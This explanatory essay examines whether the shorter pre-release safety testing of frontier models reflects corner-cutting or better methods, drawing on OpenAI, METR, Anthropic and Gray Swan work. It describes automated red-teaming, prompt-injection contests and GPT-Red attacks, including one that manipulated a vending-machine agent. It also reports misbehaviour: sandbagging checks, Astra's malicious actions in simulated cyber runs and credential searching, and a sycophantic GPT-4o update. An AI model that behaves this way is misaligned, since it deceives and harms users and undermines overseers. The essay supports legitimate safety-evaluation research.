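# Does Shorter Safety Testing of AI Models Reflect Corner-Cutting or Better Testing Methods?

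## The dispute over shorter safety testing

AI companies test each new model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards before launch. This testing used to take months for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their day. OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before launching it in 2023. Two years later, people testing its o3 model told a newspaper that they had only days.

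The companies say they can now learn as much in less time because software does a lot of the work and they no longer start from nothing with every model. Critics, several of them current or former OpenAI staff, think competition is pushing companies to cut work that still needs doing. Both press reports that started the dispute are about OpenAI.

### What testers look for

Dangerous abilities are those that would cause serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, whether someone misuses the model or it acts on its own. Behaviour is how the model acts in use, for instance whether it deceives the people it works for. Safeguards are protections such as training the model to refuse forbidden requests, and testers check whether a determined person can get past them. The results have to be read together, because weak safeguards are a flaw in any model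 but are dangerous in one that knows a lot about pathogens.

Much of the routine checking uses evaluation suites, which are fixed or self-updating sets of tests that software runs and scores. Once a suite exists, rerunning it takes mostly computer time. OpenAI tested o3 on a standard set of forbidden requests and a harder "challenge" set, and an automatic grader marked whether each answer broke company policy. The company also checked whether o3 refused harmless requests that sound alarming, such as translating a question about bombs into Spanish.

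Red-teaming is less mechanical. People, or other models, try to make the model fail or misbehave. More than 70 outside experts helped OpenAI assess GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. Companies also hire specialist firms for this work, and the red-teamers usually sign nondisclosure agreements covering details of the weaknesses they see, according to Sherwood News.

Some of the testers are third-party evaluators, bodies outside the company that test its models or review its safety claims. OpenAI uses them to run independent evaluations in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, to review its own methods, and to supply subject experts who try the model on real tasks from their field. The US and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the American findings on how the model handled practical biological research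 tasks. None of these bodies can declare a model safe, and the British institute, UK AISI, has said that the science is too young for outside evaluations to work as certification. Testing can only reduce uncertainty, and the dispute is over how much testing can reduce it in a given number of days.

Test results matter most when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A "High" rating is supposed to bring tighter security, safeguards against misuse by the public, and protections against the model acting deceptively while the company's own researchers use it heavily. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) doubted that OpenAI had properly put the protections against deception in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (2026) reported that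 the model was the company's first to reach the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Crossing a threshold also adds work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer must then apply safeguards, evaluate how well they work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A stronger model can therefore need a whole round of testing that a weaker one did not, which matters for comparisons with GPT-4.

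The company publishes a system card with its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. The card is the main public record of what testers did, and the company can revise it after launch. OpenAI added results from updated alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September 2026, and a week later added an appendix on Dots, always-on agents that run on the model.

### From GPT-4o to o3

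The dispute became public in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests were the first big chance to apply OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and testers compressed them into a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

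OpenAI did not dispute that testing took a week. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that the time was enough to complete the tests, though "squeezed", and that the team had spent the preceding weeks on dry runs so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. The team had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the company planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but would allow more time in future.

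This defence is stronger than the launch-party story suggests, because the team had rehearsed for its week of testing and had a safe alternative available. However, the preparedness team had also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores, that the group would have little time to analyse them. Finishing the tests on schedule is not enough if the people who must interpret the results are rushed. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. That would matter more with a model whose results nobody could predict.

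The second report, from that April, was the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the newspaper that they had recently been given "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. One person testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The sources attributed the shorter testing to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors.

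The most specific complaint was about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen data, in this case to find out how dangerous someone could make it. OpenAI had earlier committed to specialised tests for misuse such as the development of biological weapons. These tests need purpose-built datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, an account of the Financial Times article, reported that the company had done such testing only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Sources also objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The company said these were nearly identical to what it released.

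Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to automation. It said that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

This was a change from OpenAI's position in 2024, when it conceded after GPT-4o that the timing had been tight and promised more time. Nine months later, it defended a short schedule as the result of efficiency. OpenAI may really have automated more of its testing in between. The press accounts cannot settle that, partly because outside testers knew how many days they had with a model but not what tests OpenAI ran internally during that time. OpenAI's managers could see both, but they also had a commercial interest in launching the product.

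Complaints about short testing windows have continued since, while the companies have given outside evaluators more access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the field's science and independence. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Safety researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this fell far short of what the company had promised. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, called for a "minimum testing period" within days of the Financial Times report. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a wait of ten days, perhaps rising to 90, before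 a company may use a new model, even internally, for anything but safety testing. The proposal suggests that companies were not already waiting much longer than ten days.

### Two explanations, and a third possibility

One explanation for shorter testing is that companies are cutting corners by dropping work that would have reduced uncertainty about safety. The other is that better methods now give companies the same or greater assurance in less time.

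Neither definition depends on motive. A well-meaning team is cutting a corner if it skips an informative test for lack of time. Dropping a test whose result everyone could predict is not corner-cutting, even if the team does it only to meet a launch date.

Shorter testing can reflect both better methods and corner-cutting. Suppose a company used to spend 100 days testing a model and now spends ten. Of the 90 days removed, 60 might be due to better methods, because software now grades overnight what experts once graded by hand, and 30 to corner-cutting, because the company no longer fine-tunes the model to look for its worst-case behavior. A spokesperson who describes the automation and an aggrieved tester who describes the missing work would both be telling the truth. Whether total assurance has gone up or down depends on how much the fine-tuning would have revealed, which can't be determined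 from the number of days.

The testing may also have moved to another stage. Some of it can happen earlier in development. OpenAI turned weaknesses it found in early checkpoints of GPT-4o into tests for later ones, and a count of the final days before launch would not include that work. Testing can also continue during a staged release. OpenAI first offered deep research, a tool that browses the web and compiles reports, to subscribers on its Pro plan, then did further human probing and automated testing before offering it more widely. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

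Some testing can also shift to a company's own daily use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on long tasks with little supervision. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored access for a limited group. OpenAI saw the episode as support for releasing models in steps and learning from each one.

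That incident can support either side of the dispute. The company found the problem before the model reached the public, and it improved its tests as a result. But it found the problem only by using the model for real work, after earlier tests had missed it. Moving a check to a later stage changes who bears the risk while it runs. Testing in a sealed environment puts almost nobody at risk, testing during internal use exposes the company and anything its systems connect to, and testing after launch exposes customers and other members of the public. A shorter pre-release period with more testing afterwards may eventually produce just as much knowledge, but too late to inform the decision to release.

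Both explanations also judge current testing against past testing, but the o3 tester's complaint goes beyond that comparison. If models have become more dangerous, the level of assurance that was adequate for GPT-4 may no longer be enough, so a company could match its old standard in a tenth of the time and still test too little.

### What each side has to show

OpenAI's public statements contain the case for shorter testing in pieces. Assembled, it needs four premises:

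1. Automated tests do the work of people. Software can put questions to a model and grade the answers in hours, where expert testers needed weeks, and little is lost in the exchange.
2. Each model differs little from the last. Most of what testers learned about the previous model still holds, so they can concentrate on what has changed.
3. Tests built once can be reused. Much of the time spent on an early model went into writing questions, recruiting experts and building equipment, and later models inherit all of it.
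4. Extra days find little. Testers find most of the serious problems early, so a longer period would add cost and delay but hardly any knowledge.

OpenAI has openly relied on automation, and its account of GPT-4o shows reuse in practice. The claim that extra days of testing would find little is mostly implicit, in the statements that a week was sufficient and that the balance is good. It is still important, because automation and reuse only explain how a company can run a known list of tests faster. To justify stopping when the list is finished, the company must also believe that there is little left to find.

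The critics' case rests on three premises of their own:

5. Elicitation takes time. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools or further training. A low score after two days may only mean that the testers have not yet learned how to use the model.
6. New features bring new risks. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, argued in *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* that as systems gain access to more data and software tools there are more places for flaws to appear, and that dealing with them can take significant time and experts from dozens of fields. annawang gives long tasks, memory and swarms of cooperating models as sources of problems that are hard to bring out in a short test.
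7. Outsiders need time to check. An evaluator who gets a model days before launch can do little more than sample it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one interviewee traced short windows and limited access to the fact that companies let testers in voluntarily, so that testers "have to stay on their good side".

Several of these arguments conflict directly. If elicitation is slow, testers do find more with extra days. A new model that can browse the web, remember past conversations and work unsupervised for a day may differ a good deal from its predecessor even if their test scores are similar, and an inherited test suite may have no questions about the new abilities.

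Nothing on the companies' list answers the premise about outsiders. Even if OpenAI is right about automation, reuse, small steps and how little extra days of testing add, people outside the company would still have to take its word for it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, made this objection in the Washington Post's 2024 report, saying the public has "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own policies or back them with credible methods.

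## What the number of days does and does not measure

The reported length of a model's safety testing depends heavily on which events someone picks as its start and end. The Washington Post reported one week for GPT-4o, counting the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outside red-teamers had been testing versions of the model since early March, about ten weeks before its launch on 13 May. The March date comes from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in a list in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked it.

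The six-month figure for GPT-4 is no more reliable. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not state how long those experts had access to the model. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time anyone spent testing.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The reported number of days can vary even for one evaluator and one model. METR is a research nonprofit that assesses whether frontier AI systems could cause catastrophes. OpenAI (2025) reported in its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini that METR's work on the two models "spanned 15 days". METR reported three weeks, as quoted by miclchen. The figures would agree if OpenAI was counting working days, but the company didn't specify. Some o3 testers told the Financial Times they had "less than a week", so testers of the same model evidently had different amounts of time.

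METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. A headline could fairly report four weeks of access before launch, three weeks of evaluation, or six days for OpenAI to act on METR's findings.

Public launch may also be the wrong end point for counting days. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, published when Anthropic had kept its Claude Mythos model from the public for four months, warned against such delays unless companies also delay development and internal use. METR had similarly argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that staff can misuse a model, the model can misbehave while they use it, and thieves can steal it. A model that staff use for four months before launch has a long pre-release period, but it can do harm during that time.

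Some recent proposals therefore count the days before a company starts using a model internally. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In the version annawang prefers, the waiting period starts when the company files a fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor. Waiting 14 days before internal use offers a different protection from waiting 14 days before a public launch. The EU's code of practice recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is a different measure from either.

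### What people take the days to stand for

The number of days spent on testing doesn't show how many hours people worked, how many test runs software completed or how much computing power those runs used. It also doesn't show which risks the tests covered, how much the evaluators could see, or how much time remained to fix any problems they found. People who compare six months of testing with one week usually want to know these things.

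The same amount of human work can take days or months, depending on how many people share it. To measure how hard a task is, METR pays skilled people to attempt it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated that two such attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 specialist hours. A hundred specialists could finish that in four working days, while two would need most of a year.

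The number of test runs can also be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports 1,335 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which came from running the same 89 computing tasks 15 times each. Repeating the tasks makes the score more precise but doesn't test the model on a wider range of tasks. The amount of computing a model uses also affects its score. Opus 4.6 averaged 65.4% on these tasks at its maximum effort setting and 55.1% at low effort, where it generated 40% less output. Testers who use less computing can therefore underestimate a model even if they test it for just as many days.

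When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, test coverage went up while human scrutiny of each result probably went down. The company called the safety evaluation its most comprehensive yet, and it added harder tests where models were close to full marks on the old ones. But staff also handed more of the checking to the model, using Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It thought the risk was small for this model, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, although some of the results behind that finding may have come from software the model had helped to repair.

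Better access can be more useful than extra weeks. By its own count, METR spent three weeks each on o3 and GPT-5. It saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour would not necessarily show up there. More weeks of reading those outputs might therefore never have settled the question. With GPT-5, METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR could then conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

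METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, took only two weeks that November. METR mainly asked whether the model fitted the existing trend in abilities, and many of the checks against underestimating the model relied on specific assurances from OpenAI. Relying on a company's assurances can save an evaluator time, but it makes the evaluator somewhat less independent.

Deep access also informs the evaluator more than the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information than METR gets from just using a model, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

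The time left for repairs depends on when the results arrive. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after they had been included in the model's system card. The gap between those dates was nearly seven weeks, compared with six days for GPT-5. The drawback of starting so early was that METR tested an early snapshot of the model.

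### Testing while the model is still in training

Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 at many points in its training, before the period outsiders usually count. Some checkpoints had gone through broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which let testers see what the model could do when it wasn't refusing. Anthropic then tested the final release candidate.

Different checkpoints did best in different areas, some on biological and chemical weapons tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic included every checkpoint's scores in its final assessment, and for many dangerous abilities it reported the highest score from any checkpoint. The early tests therefore counted in the release decision.

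Suppose a company tests five checkpoints for ten days each over several months, then tests the release candidate for five days. Counting only the final tests before launch gives five days, although the company tested for 55 in total. How well the results from the earlier 50 days apply to the final model depends on how closely it resembles the checkpoints, since a late round of training can add an ability or weaken a refusal.

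Outside testers rarely take part in this earlier work. According to miclchen, the British and American government institutes that tested Opus 4.6 had a week or less with it. A short launch window can therefore accurately reflect how long outsiders had to test a model, even if it greatly understates the company's own testing.

### Work that has to happen in order

Software can run a thousand tests side by side, but some steps cannot start until others finish. Suppose that testing a model takes 12 weeks. Software can take over eight weeks of the work, and the other four consist of steps that must follow one another. If automation makes its share of the work 20 times faster, the total is

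4 + 8/20 = 4.4 weeks.

Faster software hardly helps after that, because four weeks would remain even if the automated part took no time. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

A company that finishes in one week must have done something besides automating. The automated work takes 0.4 weeks, which leaves 0.6 weeks, or about three working days, for steps that used to take four weeks. The company has moved some of those steps earlier, found a way to do them nearly seven times faster, or dropped some of them, and only dropping them could count as corner-cutting.

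The same arithmetic casts doubt on OpenAI's explanation. If necessary work filled all six months of GPT-4's testing, automation alone could have cut the total to under a week only if less than about 4% of that work (one week in 26) had to be done sequentially. That seems unlikely. It is more plausible that much of the six months was spent recruiting, waiting and building tests, that OpenAI later did a lot of work before the final week, or that it dropped some of the work.

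METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the sequence of steps in one of METR's routine measurements. Staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, by trying it on a small practice set. Then they launch about 1,000 runs on a larger set of tasks, which in theory should take about a day. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. Making the runs instantaneous would therefore save roughly one day. METR is trying to speed up the process, and more reliable equipment would presumably help.

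Fixing and retesting a model is harder to speed up. Anthropic has written on its Alignment Science Blog that if staff see signs that a model's goals have gone wrong, they look for the approximate cause, rewind part of the training, try again and repeat. Each retest has to wait for the retraining, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds a model will need. Six days between results and launch leave time for very few.

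Trials with human participants have a minimum length too. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each person had eight hours of active working time on the same programming problem, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Participants can work at the same time, and a company can recruit them before the model is ready, as OpenAI did with its human evaluators for GPT-4o. A trial like this could therefore fit into a week, but faster computers could not shorten it to an afternoon.

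### Longer tasks, longer runs

As models improve, testers have to give them longer tasks. METR tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. For o3 it was about an hour and a half. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

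A time horizon is measured in the hours that skilled people need for a task. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. A model working at five times human speed would finish a 90-minute task in 18 minutes and a 16-hour task in a little over three hours. A company can run hundreds of these tasks at once, so their length alone does not rule out a one-week test.

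The company cannot split one long task among many machines. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This limit matters when testers need several runs in a row and adjust something after each. At the same assumed speed, ten runs take three hours with the 90-minute task and 32 hours with the 16-hour one, not counting the time needed to read the results.

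Testers also need some tasks that the model cannot do, or they cannot tell where its abilities end. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks, and puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months. If that pace held for a year, 16 hours would become 128, which is about a day of continuous running at five times human speed. Each repeat would then take up a noticeable part of a one-week test.

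### When duration is a fair proxy

How long testing lasts is a fair guide to how much assurance it provides when little else has changed. If the same evaluator, with the same staff, tools and access, gets three weeks with one model and one week with a similar successor, it will almost certainly establish less about the successor. Duration is also informative when most of the steps must be done in order, as when a company is trying to fix a serious fault.

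The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 meets hardly any of these conditions. By 2025, OpenAI had more automation and tests from earlier models, and nobody has published comparable records of the staff time or computing power used in each round of testing. The fall from six months to days is therefore a good reason to ask what changed, but it does not measure any loss of assurance.

Very short testing periods are more informative than long ones. A long period doesn't guarantee thorough testing, because a model can sit untested for most of six months. If a company allows three days and reports a human trial, two rounds of repairs and a set of day-long tasks, either it did some of that work earlier or the work was less thorough than it sounds, and the company should be able to say which.

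## Whether automated tests can replace human testers

Automated tests can shorten safety testing without loss only if they find what human testers would have found. OpenAI cited automation when it defended its shorter schedule in April 2025. Since then, the company has described its automated tests in detail and compared some of them with human testers.

### What the automated tests do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several kinds of automated test, including regression tests. For these, OpenAI keeps jailbreaks (prompts that got earlier models to help with forbidden requests) and tries them on the new model. If an old jailbreak works again, the new model has lost a protection. Many such tests come from the findings of outside red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

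Regression tests can't show whether a new attack would work, so OpenAI also uses attacker models. Each gets a goal, such as making an AI agent leak private data. It tries a prompt, reads the response and revises the prompt, for as long as the company will pay for the computing power. In one test, attackers held multi-turn conversations with Astra, which passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI chose attackers that it hadn't used to train Astra, because a model can learn to resist one attacker's methods without becoming much harder to attack in general.

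Auditing agents test a model over whole conversations, with one AI model playing the user or simulating an agent's tools and another grading what the tested model does. OpenAI tests conversations about mental health and self-harm with simulated users who react to the model's answers, and it grades every reply instead of only the last one. UK AISI used an auditing tool called Inspect Petri to give Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. Other models simulated the results of Astra's commands, so no real systems were at risk. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Software ran these tests, but people at UK AISI had to come up with the scenario, which they based on real incidents.

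OpenAI also uses past conversations with real users to forecast how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation. The company removes identifying details from the conversations and has the new model write the next response. Software looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these responses and counts the known kinds. After release, OpenAI takes the same measurements on real use to check its forecasts.

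To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each took over at the same point in every task. One model simulated the tools, and another graded each run for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

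These events are too rare for people to count by hand. Astra's rate was about one in 1,600, so someone who read 1,000 of its runs would find fewer than one on average. Reading all 54,218 runs at five minutes each would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

The simulation is less exact than those counts suggest. OpenAI had a model compare each simulated run with the original and pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use inside the company, since customers give Codex different work.

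OpenAI has also checked the method's forecasts against real use. It studied about 1.3 million conversations and four models, and for GPT-5.4 it fixed its forecasts before looking at the real data, according to The Decoder. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. It predicted the rates themselves less accurately. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold. Across all categories, the simulation had mixed results compared with assuming that the old rates would continue.

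### How reusing tests saves time

How much time reuse saves depends on how many models a test serves. Suppose a team spends 400 hours building an automated test, then ten hours per model running it and checking the results. A human exercise that covers the same ground takes 100 hours per model. For *n* models, the totals are:

- automated test: 400 + 10*n* hours
- human exercise: 100*n* hours

The automated test starts to save time with the fifth model, when it has taken a total of 450 hours and the human exercise 500. After ten models, the totals are 500 and 1,000 hours.

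Automating a test shortens the launch schedule before it saves money. If the team builds the test before the first model is ready, testing that model before launch takes only ten hours instead of 100. A company can therefore greatly shorten its pre-release testing without losing any information, even though it does more work in total.

Automating a test saves time only if the test stays informative for long enough. If it stops being informative after three models, the team has spent 430 hours to save 300. OpenAI retired two of its older security tests before Astra's launch because recent models had saturated them. People also have to check that the software works. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the test.

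Human testers' work can be reused too. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that contestants made 8,648 successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 per attack, excluding staff and computing costs. The organisers turned 2,679 of the attacks into a reusable test and ran it on 15 models, including two that had not been in the contest.

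### GPT-Red and the human contestants

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained mainly for prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training it against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find different attacks. The training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent main models.

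OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑Red*, reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios when attacking GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

The human testers were the contest's 464 entrants, whose experience varied widely. On a web page, they could see how an agent responded and try again before submitting an attack. They knew exactly what harmful action they had to cause, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply had to show no sign of the attack. Entrants chose freely among 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 partway through, and it received fewer attempts than the other models.

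OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the contest. While working on an attack, GPT-Red could repeatedly query GPT-5.1 through a tool that could return the target's full response, scores from judge models, and the probabilities behind the target's choice of words. The comparison was therefore between a specialist working on one target and members of the public who divided their time among many.

The 13% also probably describes the success rate of a typical human attack, rather than the share of scenarios that the contestants broke as a group. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate, and Dziemian and colleagues found that contestants broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human result with a single attempt and no access to the target. GPT-Red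 did much better than a typical contest entry, but the comparison doesn't show that it beat the best attacks from the 464 contestants.

GPT-Red also worked outside the contest. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

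Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reported that human testers would keep covering those. By September, OpenAI was testing Astra with automated attackers that worked over several turns, so software had already taken on some of that work.

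In later contests, people still found attacks that GPT-Red's training had not covered. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the model resisted every human attack in the test set from the 2025 contest. But when Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, the model had, on average, an estimated 27% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario. Astra's figure was 8.5%, even though it had resisted 99.79% of individual attacks in OpenAI's automated test of the same type of threat. A failure rate over 15 attempts will be higher than a rate for one, but at 8.5% the problem is still far from solved.

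AI companies have kept paying for human attackers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's contest in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest that Reflection is sponsoring with other frontier companies.

### People with and without automation

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, an older study by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site where people try to get protected AI models to do things such as reveal a secret. People who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those results rest on only one or two automated solutions.

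All of these attackers were people, some of whom wrote or adapted programs to send their prompts. The study therefore compares people who automated with people who didn't, and those able to write such programs may have been better attackers to begin with. Mulla and colleagues inferred who was using automation, largely from the pattern of requests, and think they mislabelled some manual work as automated.

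Much of the advantage may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts, and manual ones averaged eight. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.995^*n*.

That comes to about 4% for eight attempts and 91% for 472. Real attempts are not independent, but software could clearly outperform a person by making more attempts, even if its attempts were no better than the person's.

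People were often quicker when they succeeded. The median manual solution took 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because few people would write a program for something they can solve in two minutes. Mulla and colleagues think that automation suits methodical searches and that people do better when a problem needs a creative leap. Their timings only partly support this, because people working by hand were 6.7 times faster on one challenge that the researchers class as a methodical search.

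The study recommends combining human testers with automated tests, with people finding promising ideas and software trying the variations. In its data, though, purely automated work succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed work 63.1%. This is only weak evidence against the recommendation, because people may have switched methods when they were stuck, but the benefit of combining them is still a hypothesis.

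### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

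OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company's offline tests, which it runs on a model before users see it, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

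Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the expert testers' vibe checks. That seems right, but none of those testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The user trial relied on human judgement too, but its participants liked the sycophantic model. Flattery is likely to do well in a trial that measures whether users like the answers. The judgement that helped came from people who knew how the model was supposed to behave and were free to notice anything.

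OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. An automated test for it might have stopped the update, and the company said afterwards that it would add one. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the test results are good.

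More days of testing might not have helped. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a shortage of time. The expert testers had already raised their doubts, and the company gave this useful evidence too little weight.

### Known failures and new ones

Software can already do a lot of the human work of finding more cases of a known failure, especially when a program can reliably recognise that failure. In a prompt-injection test, for example, software can check whether the agent sent private data. An attacker model can then try thousands of variations, and nobody has to read most of them.

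Attacker models can also find new ways to cause a known failure. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack that succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Contestants in the 2025 contest used the same class of attack in nearly 14,000 submissions, and it was their most successful strategy. It is unclear whether GPT-Red or the contestants found it first. GPT-Red may well have come up with it independently, but people had told it what kind of harm to cause.

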